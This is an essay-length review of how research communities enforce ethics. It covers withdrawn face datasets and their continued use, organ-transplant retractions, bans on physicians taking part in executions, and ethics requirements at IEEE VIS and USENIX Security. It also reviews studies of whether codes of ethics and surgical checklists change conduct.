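*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut back after outside criticism. The withdrawal of Tiny Images was the most open, and its creators were the only ones who told researchers to stop using the data. The websites for DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and a dataset based on transgender people's YouTube videos gave no reason for the removal.

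### Use after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined whether withdrawing DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M in 2019 stopped researchers from using them. They gathered papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives, meaning datasets and trained models that other people had made from the originals. One of them read a sample of about 20% to see which papers had used the data. The sampled papers published in 2020 contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. That implies hundreds of uses in all, and the true number is probably higher because the list of derivatives was incomplete. Some of the experiments may have been run before April 2019, so the figures may include people who chose the data before its withdrawal.

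Of the 73 uses of Duke's data, 72 were through derivative datasets, chiefly DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images cropped from the original video for matching pedestrians across cameras. DukeMTMC-ReID was still freely available when Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, counted papers using the Duke data at leading conferences such as CVPR and AAAI. The centre called the removal of the original data "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

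The finding exposes a gap in the current NeurIPS rule, which tells authors to stop using datasets withdrawn by their creators. Read literally, the rule would not stop a paper based on DukeMTMC-ReID unless the makers of that version had withdrawn it too. Whether a derivative should also be withdrawn depends on what was wrong with the original. Cropping a video does not fix the lack of consent from the people in it. The problem with Tiny Images was partly its labels, and a derivative could in principle include only pictures with harmless ones. Two smaller datasets drawn from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stayed in use after it was withdrawn.

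Within two months someone had uploaded the original MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. The organisers of a face recognition competition at ICCV 2019, a major computer vision conference, let entrants download its cropped faces, and Huawei and another company provided prize money. In November 2019, Microsoft's own researchers reported using the dataset to train a system that analyses facial movements, and they released a smaller version of it. Peng and colleagues also found 20 public code repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Its licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 repositories offered such models under commercial licences.

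Microsoft never told anyone to stop using its dataset, which could explain why people kept using it. But Luccioni and colleagues report that Tiny Images also continued to circulate and appear in research, even though its creators had clearly told people to stop. The instruction may still have reduced use.

More recent withdrawals have had similar limits. LAION-5B is a collection of links to 5 billion captioned images on the web. Its developers took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it, and in August 2024 they released a version without the links he had found. This was a better response than deleting a web page, since users received a reason and a replacement, but it could not change the models that people had already trained on the original. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that a follow-up dataset by another group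 overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both drew on the same archive of web pages.

Journals can take the stronger measure of retracting papers. A retired engineer had downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and uploaded them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets. Researchers then trained neural networks on them to tell autistic children from others. By late 2025, Springer Nature had retracted five of these papers and planned to retract 33 more, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The publisher was concerned about reliability as well as ethics, and unreliable data are a more familiar reason for retraction than missing consent.

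Retractions do not necessarily reach the next user either. Journals have also retracted papers based on health datasets of unknown origin, including one for predicting strokes. In July 2026 a new preprint defended its use of that dataset on the grounds that more than 100 articles had used it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) notes that the figure came from a critic's work on how unreliable the data were.

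### Repression and military funding

The clearest link to repression in these cases is through Chinese surveillance companies. Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk all tested software on DukeMTMC or datasets based on it, as did two military academies. In a 2019 article on the tracking of the Uyghur minority, the New York Times named all four companies among the suppliers of face recognition to Chinese police. According to Harvey, SenseTime also used MS-Celeb-1M in a paper on inferring traits such as race and "narrow eyes" from a face.

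These facts show that companies equipping the police did research with the data, but not that the police's systems contained anything learned from it. A Duke spokesman said the university had "no way of knowing" how people had used its dataset. The SenseTime paper is more closely connected to the harm than the others, because software that sorts faces by ethnic features would obviously be useful to a government tracking an ethnic minority.

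American researchers have their own military connections. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 documents from US Defense Department calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. They used search software and a statistical model of topics to find calls about AI, then read selected ones closely. They were interested in the distinction between applied research and basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular application in mind and which many scientists consider morally safer.

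The US Department of Defense's funding calls often blurred the line between basic research and military use. A 2024 fellowship programme asked for "blue sky" research but required it to be relevant to long-term national security. A call for basic research on laser-based sensing suggested that the work could support field artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues argue that such calls teach researchers to think about problems as the military does, while the word "basic" lets them avoid asking how their work will be used. They also report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the department. In a debate there over military funding, the category of "non-weapons" research included an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher, because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

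Calls for proposals show what the Department of Defense hoped to buy, but not what the funded researchers did or whether their results reached a battlefield. The examples chosen for close reading are also not presented as typical. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) discusses the universities, which could have refused DARPA money or had a committee review each project before accepting it.

### Who has investigated

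Outsiders did most of the investigating in these cases. Harvey and LaPlace traced the face datasets, journalists questioned the institutions, and academics examined the papers. The institutions that held the internal records said much less. Microsoft gave a newspaper a short statement. Duke's review board investigated, but the public learned its findings from a spokesman's email to the student newspaper.

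The Duke computer scientist Carlo Tomasi, who had supervised the work on DukeMTMC, took full responsibility in Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019) and apologised to everyone his team had recorded. The creators of Tiny Images apologised on their web page. Unlike the German medical apologies, both came while the people responsible could still do something about the data. But neither was made on behalf of a profession. The responses that Luccioni and colleagues list for their six datasets all came from the creators or their institutions, and none from a conference or a computing society.

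In 2018, NeurIPS dropped the abbreviation NIPS after complaints that it invited sexist jokes. The change concerned how welcome women felt at the conference and involved no inquiry into the research it had published.

### The argument from distance

Many researchers would reject the charge of complicity on the grounds that general-purpose research is too far from its eventual uses. A hospital or a secret police force can use the same method for tracking moving shapes, and its inventor doesn't choose who uses it or hear about the use. Tomasi made a version of this argument when he wrote that he had never worked on face recognition and had recorded the video to study the motion of objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". His group had also worked on eye disease in infants and on interpreting American Sign Language.

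The argument is strong for a general training algorithm, which contributes about equally to everything built with it, but weaker for DukeMTMC. Its creators designed their performance measures for applications such as "sports, security, or surveillance", as Peng and colleagues point out, so they had surveillance in mind from the beginning. A benchmark for following pedestrians between cameras is also much closer to mass surveillance than a faster way to multiply matrices is, and on Lepora and Goodin's account, closeness increases complicity.

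Peng and colleagues instead separate blame from responsibility. Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still be well placed to make it less likely. They would therefore give conference program committees some responsibility for prohibiting research on technologies that could be used to violate human rights. Because this principle doesn't depend on blame, it gives a conference a reason to act without first proving that any author was complicit, but it can't settle whether machine learning has something to apologise for.

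Researchers are also less distant from a harm when more is known about it. In 2014 Tomasi's team could not have known which companies would download their video. By the summer of 2019 newspapers had published the companies' names and the review board's finding, and anyone who chose DukeMTMC-ReID for a new project after that could have looked them up.

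## Before-and-after evidence on rules with a penalty

Researchers who used a withdrawn face dataset could still publish their results, so the withdrawal had little effect on them. Some professional bodies and venues have threatened to revoke a certificate, retract a paper or reject a submission when someone breaks a rule. The obvious way to test such a rule is to compare what people did before and after it took effect. That requires a record of what they did, and a penalty gives them a reason to hide it. There is almost no public record of what people did in executions.

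### Anesthesiologists and executions

The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions for decades, but states that kill prisoners by lethal injection have still found doctors to help. Stein's *Doctors' association draws line on lethal injections*, in the Washington Post, reported that in 2010 about half of the 35 states that carried out executions required a doctor to be present at each one. Anesthesiologists advised prison officials on dosages in some states, and inserted the catheters and infused the drugs themselves in others.

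On 15 February 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists in the field, adopted the medical association's position as one of its own professional standards, so an anesthesiologist who took part in a lethal injection could lose certification. Stein reported that the board had decided to revoke participants' certificates, but the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) uses the word "may", which leaves it some discretion. Anesthesiologists can hold a state licence without certification, but most hospitals require certification. The board took no position on the death penalty. Its secretary, Mark Rockoff, worried that medicalised executions would make operating rooms look like death chambers to patients who were already frightened, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *American Board of Anesthesiologists Bars Participation in Executions*.

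The best evidence that the rule deterred anyone comes from interviews. Within three months, several anesthesiologists told Stein that it had had a chilling effect, including some who had worked as execution consultants or testified in death penalty cases. One who had advised his state on dosages expected the rule to deter him and called the threat to his certificate "a big deal". These doctors were describing their intentions. Those who criticised the policy would not give their names and had a reason to stress how harsh it was.

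The board had disciplined nobody by then. In June 2011 the philosophers Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby knew of no physician who had lost the ability to practise over an execution, according to The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011). Anesthesiologists may have obeyed the rule, or the board may never have learned who broke it. Because of secrecy about execution teams, outsiders cannot count the anesthesiologists on them before and after 2010. When the board restated its policy in May 2014, it noted that some states had sought anesthesiologists' help but did not mention revoking any certificates.

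States continued to execute people by lethal injection, with 40 executions in 2010 and eight in the first two months of 2011. All but one of the 34 states with the death penalty allowed or required physicians to take part, and California's regulations gave them tasks that the American Medical Association's code expressly forbids. A state that lost its anesthesiologist could look for a doctor in another specialty, because no other medical body had threatened so harsh a penalty. Ohio and Washington had recently switched from three drugs to one, and a simpler procedure may need less expert help. If anesthesiologists did withdraw, the board's rule would be only one possible reason. The rule also could not deter doctors who had never heard of it, and surveys have found that many physicians did not know their profession's position on executions.

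Nelson and Ashby opposed the penalty, arguing that doctors can reduce the risk of a botched execution and that a professional association may censure or expel a member but should not take away a doctor's livelihood. They also noted that a state could get around the rule by barring professional bodies from punishing execution doctors, as Washington and Oregon do for doctors who take part in physician-assisted suicide. The withdrawal of psychologists from detainee work at Guantánamo is better evidence that the threat of losing a credential can change conduct, because the military announced both the order and the reason for it.

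### Organs from executed prisoners

Chinese hospitals have transplanted organs from executed prisoners, who could not freely consent. Transplant societies and medical journals in other countries responded by refusing research that relied on such organs. The penalty is rejection, or retraction if the problem is discovered after publication.

Journals enforced this rule late, and researchers who left out information about donors faced no penalty until outsiders searched the literature. An article in *BMJ Open* highlighted many published papers whose organs might have come from executed prisoners. The journal *Renal Failure* then asked the researchers behind a 2014 study of lung transplants where the organs had come from, and wrote to their institutions as well. Nobody replied, and the editors published a warning to readers, *Expression of concern* (2020).

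Three retractions by the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2019 show what evidence authors could produce when an editor asked. In July the journal retracted a study of cancers that developed after liver transplants. Its authors insisted that all the organs were donated voluntarily but supplied neither an ethics approval nor consent forms, according to the notice, *Retraction* (2019). In September it retracted a study of organ rejection whose authors did not answer questions about the donors and could not document ethics approval either, according to *Retraction* (2019).

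In November, *PLOS ONE* withdrew a paper on hepatitis C after liver transplantation. The researchers had sent the journal an ethics approval and consent forms for the donors, but the approval was dated after they had begun recruiting patients, and they never explained where the organs came from or how the donors had died. The original paper had included the sentence "No organ trafficking involved", according to *Retraction* (2019). An editor who checked only whether the paper had an ethics statement would have passed it.

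The first author's defence was that the team had studied the recipients and had taken no part in organ donation or surgery. This points to a basic weakness of the publication rule, which penalises researchers although other people decide where a hospital gets its organs. A researcher could change the research substantively by refusing to study patients whose donors nobody would identify. The hospital could still carry out the transplant, because it operates to treat patients and does not need a journal's approval.

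One retracted study of liver cancer included statements of approval from two hospitals' review boards. It covered transplants from January 2002 to December 2007, when China had no voluntary donation programme, so the editors had strong reason to doubt the source of every organ in it. The notice, *RETRACTION*, also lists duplicated graphs, so ethics was not the only reason for withdrawing the paper.

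Some Chinese transplant papers now address the source of the organs directly. For example, *Gut Microbiota Dysbiosis in BK Polyomavirus-Infected Renal Transplant Recipients*, a study from a Beijing hospital, states in its ethics statement that no organ came from an executed prisoner and names the national system that allocated the organs. This gives an investigator something to check, which the older papers did not. The statement may reflect a real change in where the organs came from, but journals are not the only possible cause. China had other reasons to create the voluntary programme and the allocation system, including criticism from foreign doctors and governments.

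Bramstedt and Xu (2019), in *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China*, compared the guidelines of 11 Chinese journals active in transplant research with those they had examined in 2008. Among other things, they checked whether the journals required ethics approval and consent. Stricter guidelines would be progress, but only hospital records could show whether surgeons had changed their practice.

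### Review before the work starts

Retraction comes too late to protect the people in a study. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with the disease for four decades without treating them. In response, Congress passed a law in 1974 that made review by an institutional board a condition of federal money for research on people. An institution that ignored the rule risked its funding, and the board could stop or change a study before anyone took part.

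Comparing abuses before and after 1974 would overstate the law's effect, because newspapers had already exposed the Tuskegee study and public anger gave researchers and officials their own reasons to be careful. Evidence about what review boards ask researchers to change is more useful. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) cites a study of the boards that reviewed one clinical trial planned for several hospitals. The boards asked for changes to the trial's logistics, procedures and consent forms. These are changes to what researchers do, which impact statements are rarely claimed to achieve.

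An ethics committee made Besançon and Isenberg, who study how people read charts and images, move an online study of graphic images to a room where the researchers could be present. They think this reduced the risk but cannot tell whether it protected anyone in practice. They also cite research showing that different committees' requests are rarely consistent with one another. If one hospital's committee demands a change that another does not, some participants get less protection than others or some researchers do unnecessary work.

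Boards can also miss a problem because it falls outside their legal remit. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without their consent, to see whether they would accept it. When peer reviewers told the researchers to consult their institutional board, the board decided that the work did not involve human subjects, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. A leading security conference accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the controversy. The board's decision settled the legal question but did not address how the researchers had treated the developers, who had spent time on code the researchers knew was bad.

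Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial in a public database as a condition of publishing it. The rule influences what happens before a study starts, because researchers must publicly state what they plan to measure, and the entry's date shows if they registered late. Registration is harder to do after the fact than an ethics statement, which an author can write on the day of submission. But the number of registrations measures only compliance. Checking whether researchers kept to their plans requires comparing each entry with the published paper, which is impossible if the entry is vague.

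### Approval on paper

Reporting an ethics approval does not guarantee that research participants were protected. Besançon and other researchers found that authors at a research institute in Marseille had reported the same approval number in more than 248 papers, although the papers covered different populations, samples and countries. The investigation has so far led to more than 70 retractions and raised ethical or legal concerns about 853 of the institute's articles. The number would have looked valid to anyone reading a single paper, and the pattern became visible only when investigators compared hundreds of them.

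Afterwards, people began to scrutinise Besançon's own papers, some of which gave no approval number. Publishers and universities investigated and cleared them. The researchers had either followed the required procedures or had none to follow, but had not said so. Inria, the French computing institute where Besançon had been a doctoral student, had no specific process for such studies until fairly recently. So whether a paper reports an approval is an unreliable sign of whether its participants were protected.

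This led Besançon and Isenberg to check 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of IEEE VIS, the main conference on data visualisation. The publisher, the engineering association IEEE, requires papers on human participants to report ethics board review and consent, or explain why there was neither. Of the 189 papers with human participants, 26 reported both approval and consent, and six of those also gave an approval number. The proportion reporting both did not improve, with 14 of 93 papers in 2024 and 12 of 96 in 2025. The rule had existed since at least January 2023, but the conference had not enforced it.

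The results depend partly on judgment, because a different researcher read each year's papers. The researchers used a language model as a check, and it was right in 11 of the 25 cases from 2025 where it flatly disagreed with the human reader. Errors of this size would not change the overall picture. At least two published papers still had "Redacted" in place of the ethics board's name, because nobody had restored it after anonymous review.

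Five of the six complete papers had authors from a research group at Inria that had been under investigation. The sample is tiny, and members of one group may learn good habits from each other. Still, the pattern suggests that authors learn more from seeing a colleague investigated than from a sentence in a publisher's manual.

Two conferences in the field soon began enforcing ethics reporting. IEEE VR, a virtual reality conference for which Besançon was a program chair, announced that in 2026 it would reject without review any paper that did not report ethics approval. The chairs were lenient in doubtful cases and trusted what authors told them about their institutions' rules. The form had a box for approval but none for studies that a board had declared exempt, which confused some authors, who then contradicted themselves in the free-text field. IEEE VIS chose a softer penalty for 2026.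 Reviewers flagged papers with inadequate statements, and the conference asked the authors to add the information when they revised the paper. Either policy may lead authors who expect the question next year to apply to a board before starting a study.

### The ethics section at USENIX Security

The USENIX Security Symposium is one of the four leading conferences on computer security and the first of them to require every author to write about ethics. Its call for papers first mentioned ethics in 2013, in a single sentence, and in 2022 it set up an ethics committee to examine papers that reviewers had flagged. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) searched the papers of all four conferences for ethics terms. These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of all papers and in 28.3% of those at USENIX Security.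 Authors were therefore writing more about ethics well before any general requirement, perhaps partly because more security research now involves human participants.

For 2025, USENIX, the association that runs the conference, required an ethics section in every submission and allowed an extra page for it. In the first of the year's two submission cycles, the conference rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because the section was missing. Many authors had not noticed the new rule. A paper on pure cryptography could be rejected for not including a sentence explaining why it raised no ethical issue.

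*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the program chairs' report that they rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If the 245 rejections made up more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 papers and the second had at least 1,160, so the rate of these rejections fell to about 9% or less. These figures cover all the submission policies, including a new rule on sharing data and code, so the fall does not measure ethics sections alone. Authors seem to have learned quickly, but the chairs may also have become less strict or given clearer instructions.

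USENIX set stricter rules for the ethics discussion for 2026. Authors had to put it in a separate appendix called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs could reject a paper if the appendix had the wrong name. Authors also had to attest that they had read the guidelines, considered the ethics of the research and believed they had done it ethically, and that the appendix complied. The guidelines asked for a stakeholder analysis, which means identifying everyone the research could affect and working out how. This addressed a gap in earlier papers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four conferences in 2024 and found that authors mostly reported ethics board approval, protection of participants and disclosure of security flaws to those who could fix them, with little weighing of harms against benefits.

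Evidence that any of this changed the research itself comes mainly from 20 interviews by Hantke and colleagues, half with senior researchers and half with juniors. More than half of the interviewees explicitly said that ethics sections help them reflect on their work. One had thought more about ethics for the 2025 conference than for any other and now uses that thinking as a baseline for new papers. A requirement at submission could change conduct mainly by leading researchers who write an ethics section for one paper to plan the next one differently. One research group revised its own process and wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) to improve how it identifies the people its work could affect. It shared the guide with others preparing papers for the conference.

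Other interviewees described box-ticking. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A former chair had found that almost everyone hated the requirement, mainly because of the rejections. Another senior researcher compared it to strict password rules, which lead people to choose weaker passwords or reuse old ones. Defenders of the requirement answered that the worst ethical problems tend to appear in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to them, and that only a requirement for everyone reaches those authors. This is a good argument for asking every author about ethics, but a weaker one for rejecting a sound paper because the section is missing.

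The interviewees were probably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues, since they had agreed to an interview about it, and they may have exaggerated their own conscientiousness. Two admissions of copying among them suggest that the practice is common elsewhere. A senior interviewee believed that researchers could no longer get away with dubious studies that had been possible 15 years earlier. If so, the change would be due to a period of growing attention to ethics, most of it before the 2025 rule.

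The ethics committees at security conferences see only finished work, as machine learning's ethics reviewers do. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds. Junior researchers wanted to consult the committees while planning their studies, but an earlier service of that kind closed because few people used it. Hantke and colleagues mention two proposals for considering ethics earlier, one to have researchers register their studies in advance, as medical researchers do, and the other to create shared review boards for security research.

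In July 2026 USENIX dropped the requirement for an ethics appendix in its call for the 2027 conference. Authors are now "strongly encouraged" to include one, and reviewers may ask for more information if the discussion is inadequate. The conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX kept the mandatory appendix on sharing data and code, and acceptance still depends on authors making public whatever they can. It may have treated the two appendices differently because a committee can open a link to see whether the code is there, but can't tell from a page of text whether the authors thought about ethics before they ran the study.

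The change allows a comparison that the original rule did not. The first papers accepted under the voluntary policy will appear after 14 January 2027. In 2024, 28.3% of papers used ethics terms. If the share discussing ethics is still far higher than that, the two mandatory years probably created a habit, although some of the papers will be resubmissions written under the old rule. If the share falls back to the 2024 level, most authors were writing the section because they had to. Researchers could then interview the authors who stopped and ask whether they had also stopped considering, before an experiment, whom it might harm.

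## Surveys and experiments on whether codes and checklists change conduct

Before-and-after comparisons seldom show whether the people who broke a rule had ever heard of it. Researchers can survey people to find out, and can also run experiments in which only some people see a code. Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. The main exception is research on surgical checklists, which can use hospitals' counts of deaths.

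### Doctors and lethal injection

In 1980, the American Medical Association first told doctors not to take part in executions. *In the execution chamber* (Robeznieks, 2004), published in the association's newspaper, explains that, as well as giving the injection, the ban covers monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, choosing the injection site, giving technical advice and testing the equipment.

Farber, Davis and colleagues (2000), in *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment*, asked doctors whether it was acceptable for physicians to do eight things the American Medical Association forbids and four it allows. Of the 482 who replied, 80% accepted at least one forbidden act, 53% accepted five or more and 34% accepted all eight. Support was lowest for injecting the drugs, at 43%, and highest for determining when death occurred, at 74%. Only 51% of the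 doctors surveyed replied, and those with strong views on the death penalty may have been more likely to do so. Even if all the others rejected all eight acts, about two in five of the doctors surveyed would have accepted at least one.

*Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection* (2001), by the same group, surveyed a random sample of 1,000 practising physicians about what they would do themselves. Of those who replied, 41% said they would perform at least one forbidden act and 25% said they would perform five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

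It is hard to blame the code for failing when, as the 3% figure shows, almost nobody had heard of it. Jonathan Groner, an Ohio surgeon who campaigned against lethal injection, complained to Robeznieks that the association had not publicised its policies widely. Telling doctors about the rule might help, but other results in the survey make this look less promising. Doctors were more willing to take part if they approved of the death penalty or of assisted suicide, or felt that they had a duty to society. A doctor who considers an execution a public duty may well read the association's opinion and disagree with it. The survey did not compare informed doctors with uninformed ones, so it cannot show how many would change their minds if they knew the rule.

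Stated willingness on a questionnaire is also a poor guide to conduct. American states executed 191 people between 2001 and October 2004, so very few of the doctors who said yes would ever have been asked to take part. Doctors who took part were hard to study. Arthur Zitrin, a retired psychiatrist who tried to have their licences revoked, said that prisons paid them in cash and withheld their names.

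One Georgia internist told Robeznieks that he had stopped monitoring executions about six months earlier because of "too much harassment", though he still had no objection to the death penalty. His case fits Farber and colleagues' earlier suggestion that doctors take part in executions partly because their peers attach no stigma to it. But this is a single case, and he may have had other reasons to stop.

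### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, has had a code since 1972 and intends it to guide ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. In pilot interviews, people had trouble recalling ethical decisions they had made at work or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. The researchers therefore wrote short scenarios, most based on questions programmers had posted to an online forum, and adapted others from an earlier study of business students.

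The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each of 11 scenarios, everyone then chose one of two actions or answered "unsure".

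The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario between participants who saw the code and those who did not, among either students or professionals. They tracked whether students opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page that led to it, and excluding the two who did neither did not change this result. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code and 21 of the 56 who did not said they would write software to evade a test.

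The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not see it, but even that gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the 11 scenarios tested. In other scenarios, almost everyone made the better choice without the code. One asked students to choose between taking an employer's source code home and staying late at the office. Of the 34 students in the group not shown the code, 32 chose to stay late, as did 27 of the 29 in the other group.

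Members of the control group had just read that their employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general reminder about ethics, rather than to no guidance at all. This is a fair test of most codes, because a professional society's code usually reaches people who already know they are supposed to behave well.

McNamara and colleagues note that in several earlier experiments, mostly in business, people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, while two others found no effect, so the evidence across professions is mixed. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the ACM experiment and several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The ACM experiment is too small to support so strong a conclusion. A safer one is that reading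 a code once, shortly before deciding, has at most a modest effect on what developers say they would do.

One explanation is that codes are too general to settle a particular case. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites research showing that ethical frameworks often lack practical guidance, so organisations can use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

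Another result fits this explanation. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar news stories might influence developers more than a code does. However, they did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. The students may also have remembered that Volkswagen was caught and had to pay some $30 billion, in which case the story deterred them by showing the penalty for cheating. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few for a comparison.

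### Surgical checklists

A checklist is more specific than a code because it prompts particular actions at a particular moment. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is meant to get the operating team to communicate and to make care more consistent. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, tried it in eight hospitals around the world. The proportion of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of publication.

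A much larger test followed in Ontario, where from July 2010 the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. Most hospitals used a Canadian version of the list. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a drop of up to 20% in the odds of dying, but not with the halving seen in 2009.

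Hospitals' self-reported compliance may explain part of the difference. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% in every later period. Leape, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* also reports gaps that researchers saw while observing operations.

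Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations, even after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell by about three quarters for patients whose teams completed it, and did not fall for the rest. This comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams probably skipped items most often in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

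Training is the other main explanation. Apart from the 2009 study, the only studies with gains of similar size either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists that covered patients from before the operation until they went home. Ontario required no team training. This could matter because the checklist works by making a surgeon, an anesthesiologist and a nurse stop and talk to one another. Without practice and a surgeon who takes the pause seriously, a nurse can fill in the form while the others carry on. Yet 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported using a special intervention or educational programme, so having some training was not enough. Its content and the support of senior staff may have mattered more.

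The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and its hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which can improve performance by itself. Hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had decided whether to publish its own results, readers might have seen mainly the six that improved.

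Critics of the Ontario study fairly object that the researchers began measuring only three months after each hospital's start date, and a new routine may take longer to settle. Longer-term results from Scotland look better. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. The researchers saw no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, so we cannot attribute the whole fall to the checklist.

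Elsewhere the results vary widely. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of more than 45,000 patients in 28 European countries in which researchers found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates in individual countries. It also gives before-and-after figures from hospitals, with complications falling from 21.4% to 5.5% in the Philippines and from 12.4% to 8.0% in England. A checklist can prevent more harm where complications are more common, so Ontario's hospitals, with a complication rate below 4%, had less to gain.

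The surgical evidence gives limited support to checklists in other fields. A surgical team uses its list just before the incision, when there is still time to give a missed antibiotic, and the hospital knows within a month whether the patient survived. Authors complete the NeurIPS checklist after the study, often alone, and nobody routinely finds out whether the harms they described occurred.

### When computer scientists think about harm

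In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers from 10 North American universities about when they consider the unintended consequences of their work. Nine worked mainly on AI or related subjects. All 20 said researchers should think about such consequences, and 18 had already had a project that produced some, but none tried to anticipate them as a regular part of research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none.

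The researchers mostly considered possible harms in advance only when they had to write something, such as a grant application, a review board submission or a conference ethics statement. These requirements make them think about harms, but usually too late to change the study's design. One doctoral student observed that statements prompt people to consider consequences while writing the paper, not while designing the study. Another, who worked on computer vision, called the broader impact statement a bandage on a deeper wound, because reviewers hardly weigh it and it does not address whether anyone should pursue the project.

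The researchers also gave reasons for leaving the problem to others. Some trusted their institutional review board to catch it, although under US federal rules on human subjects research, boards should not consider effects on society at large. Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. Others believed nobody would use a research prototype, but one who shared that belief released a demonstration system and received more than a million hostile inputs from people testing it. One researcher's computer vision project had made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people". The researcher had not foreseen this and did not react afterwards, accepting it because it was more or less why the agency paid for the work, so it is hard to call the result unintended.

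Publication pressure made all this worse. Interviewees described considering consequences as extra work that slowed them down, and one associate professor said that AI researchers can go from starting a project to finishing a paper in three months. None of the interviewees used existing tools such as the Envisioning Cards, a deck designed to help teams think through a product's social effects.

Despite this, 13 of the interviewees described an unexpected consequence that had influenced their later research. Some adjusted a project or consulted an expert, and three dropped a project or an idea. One changed topic after Reddit commenters raised a problem she had not thought of. Another proposed an idea at the start of his doctorate, and his supervisor turned it down because people could misuse it. In both of these cases, the choice of project changed because of other people's objections rather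 than a code or a form.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and they rely on self-reports. But people tend to exaggerate how conscientious they are when asked about ethics, so the interviewees' admissions that they rarely plan for harm are more believable than claims that they usually do would be.

### What security researchers want from ethics rules

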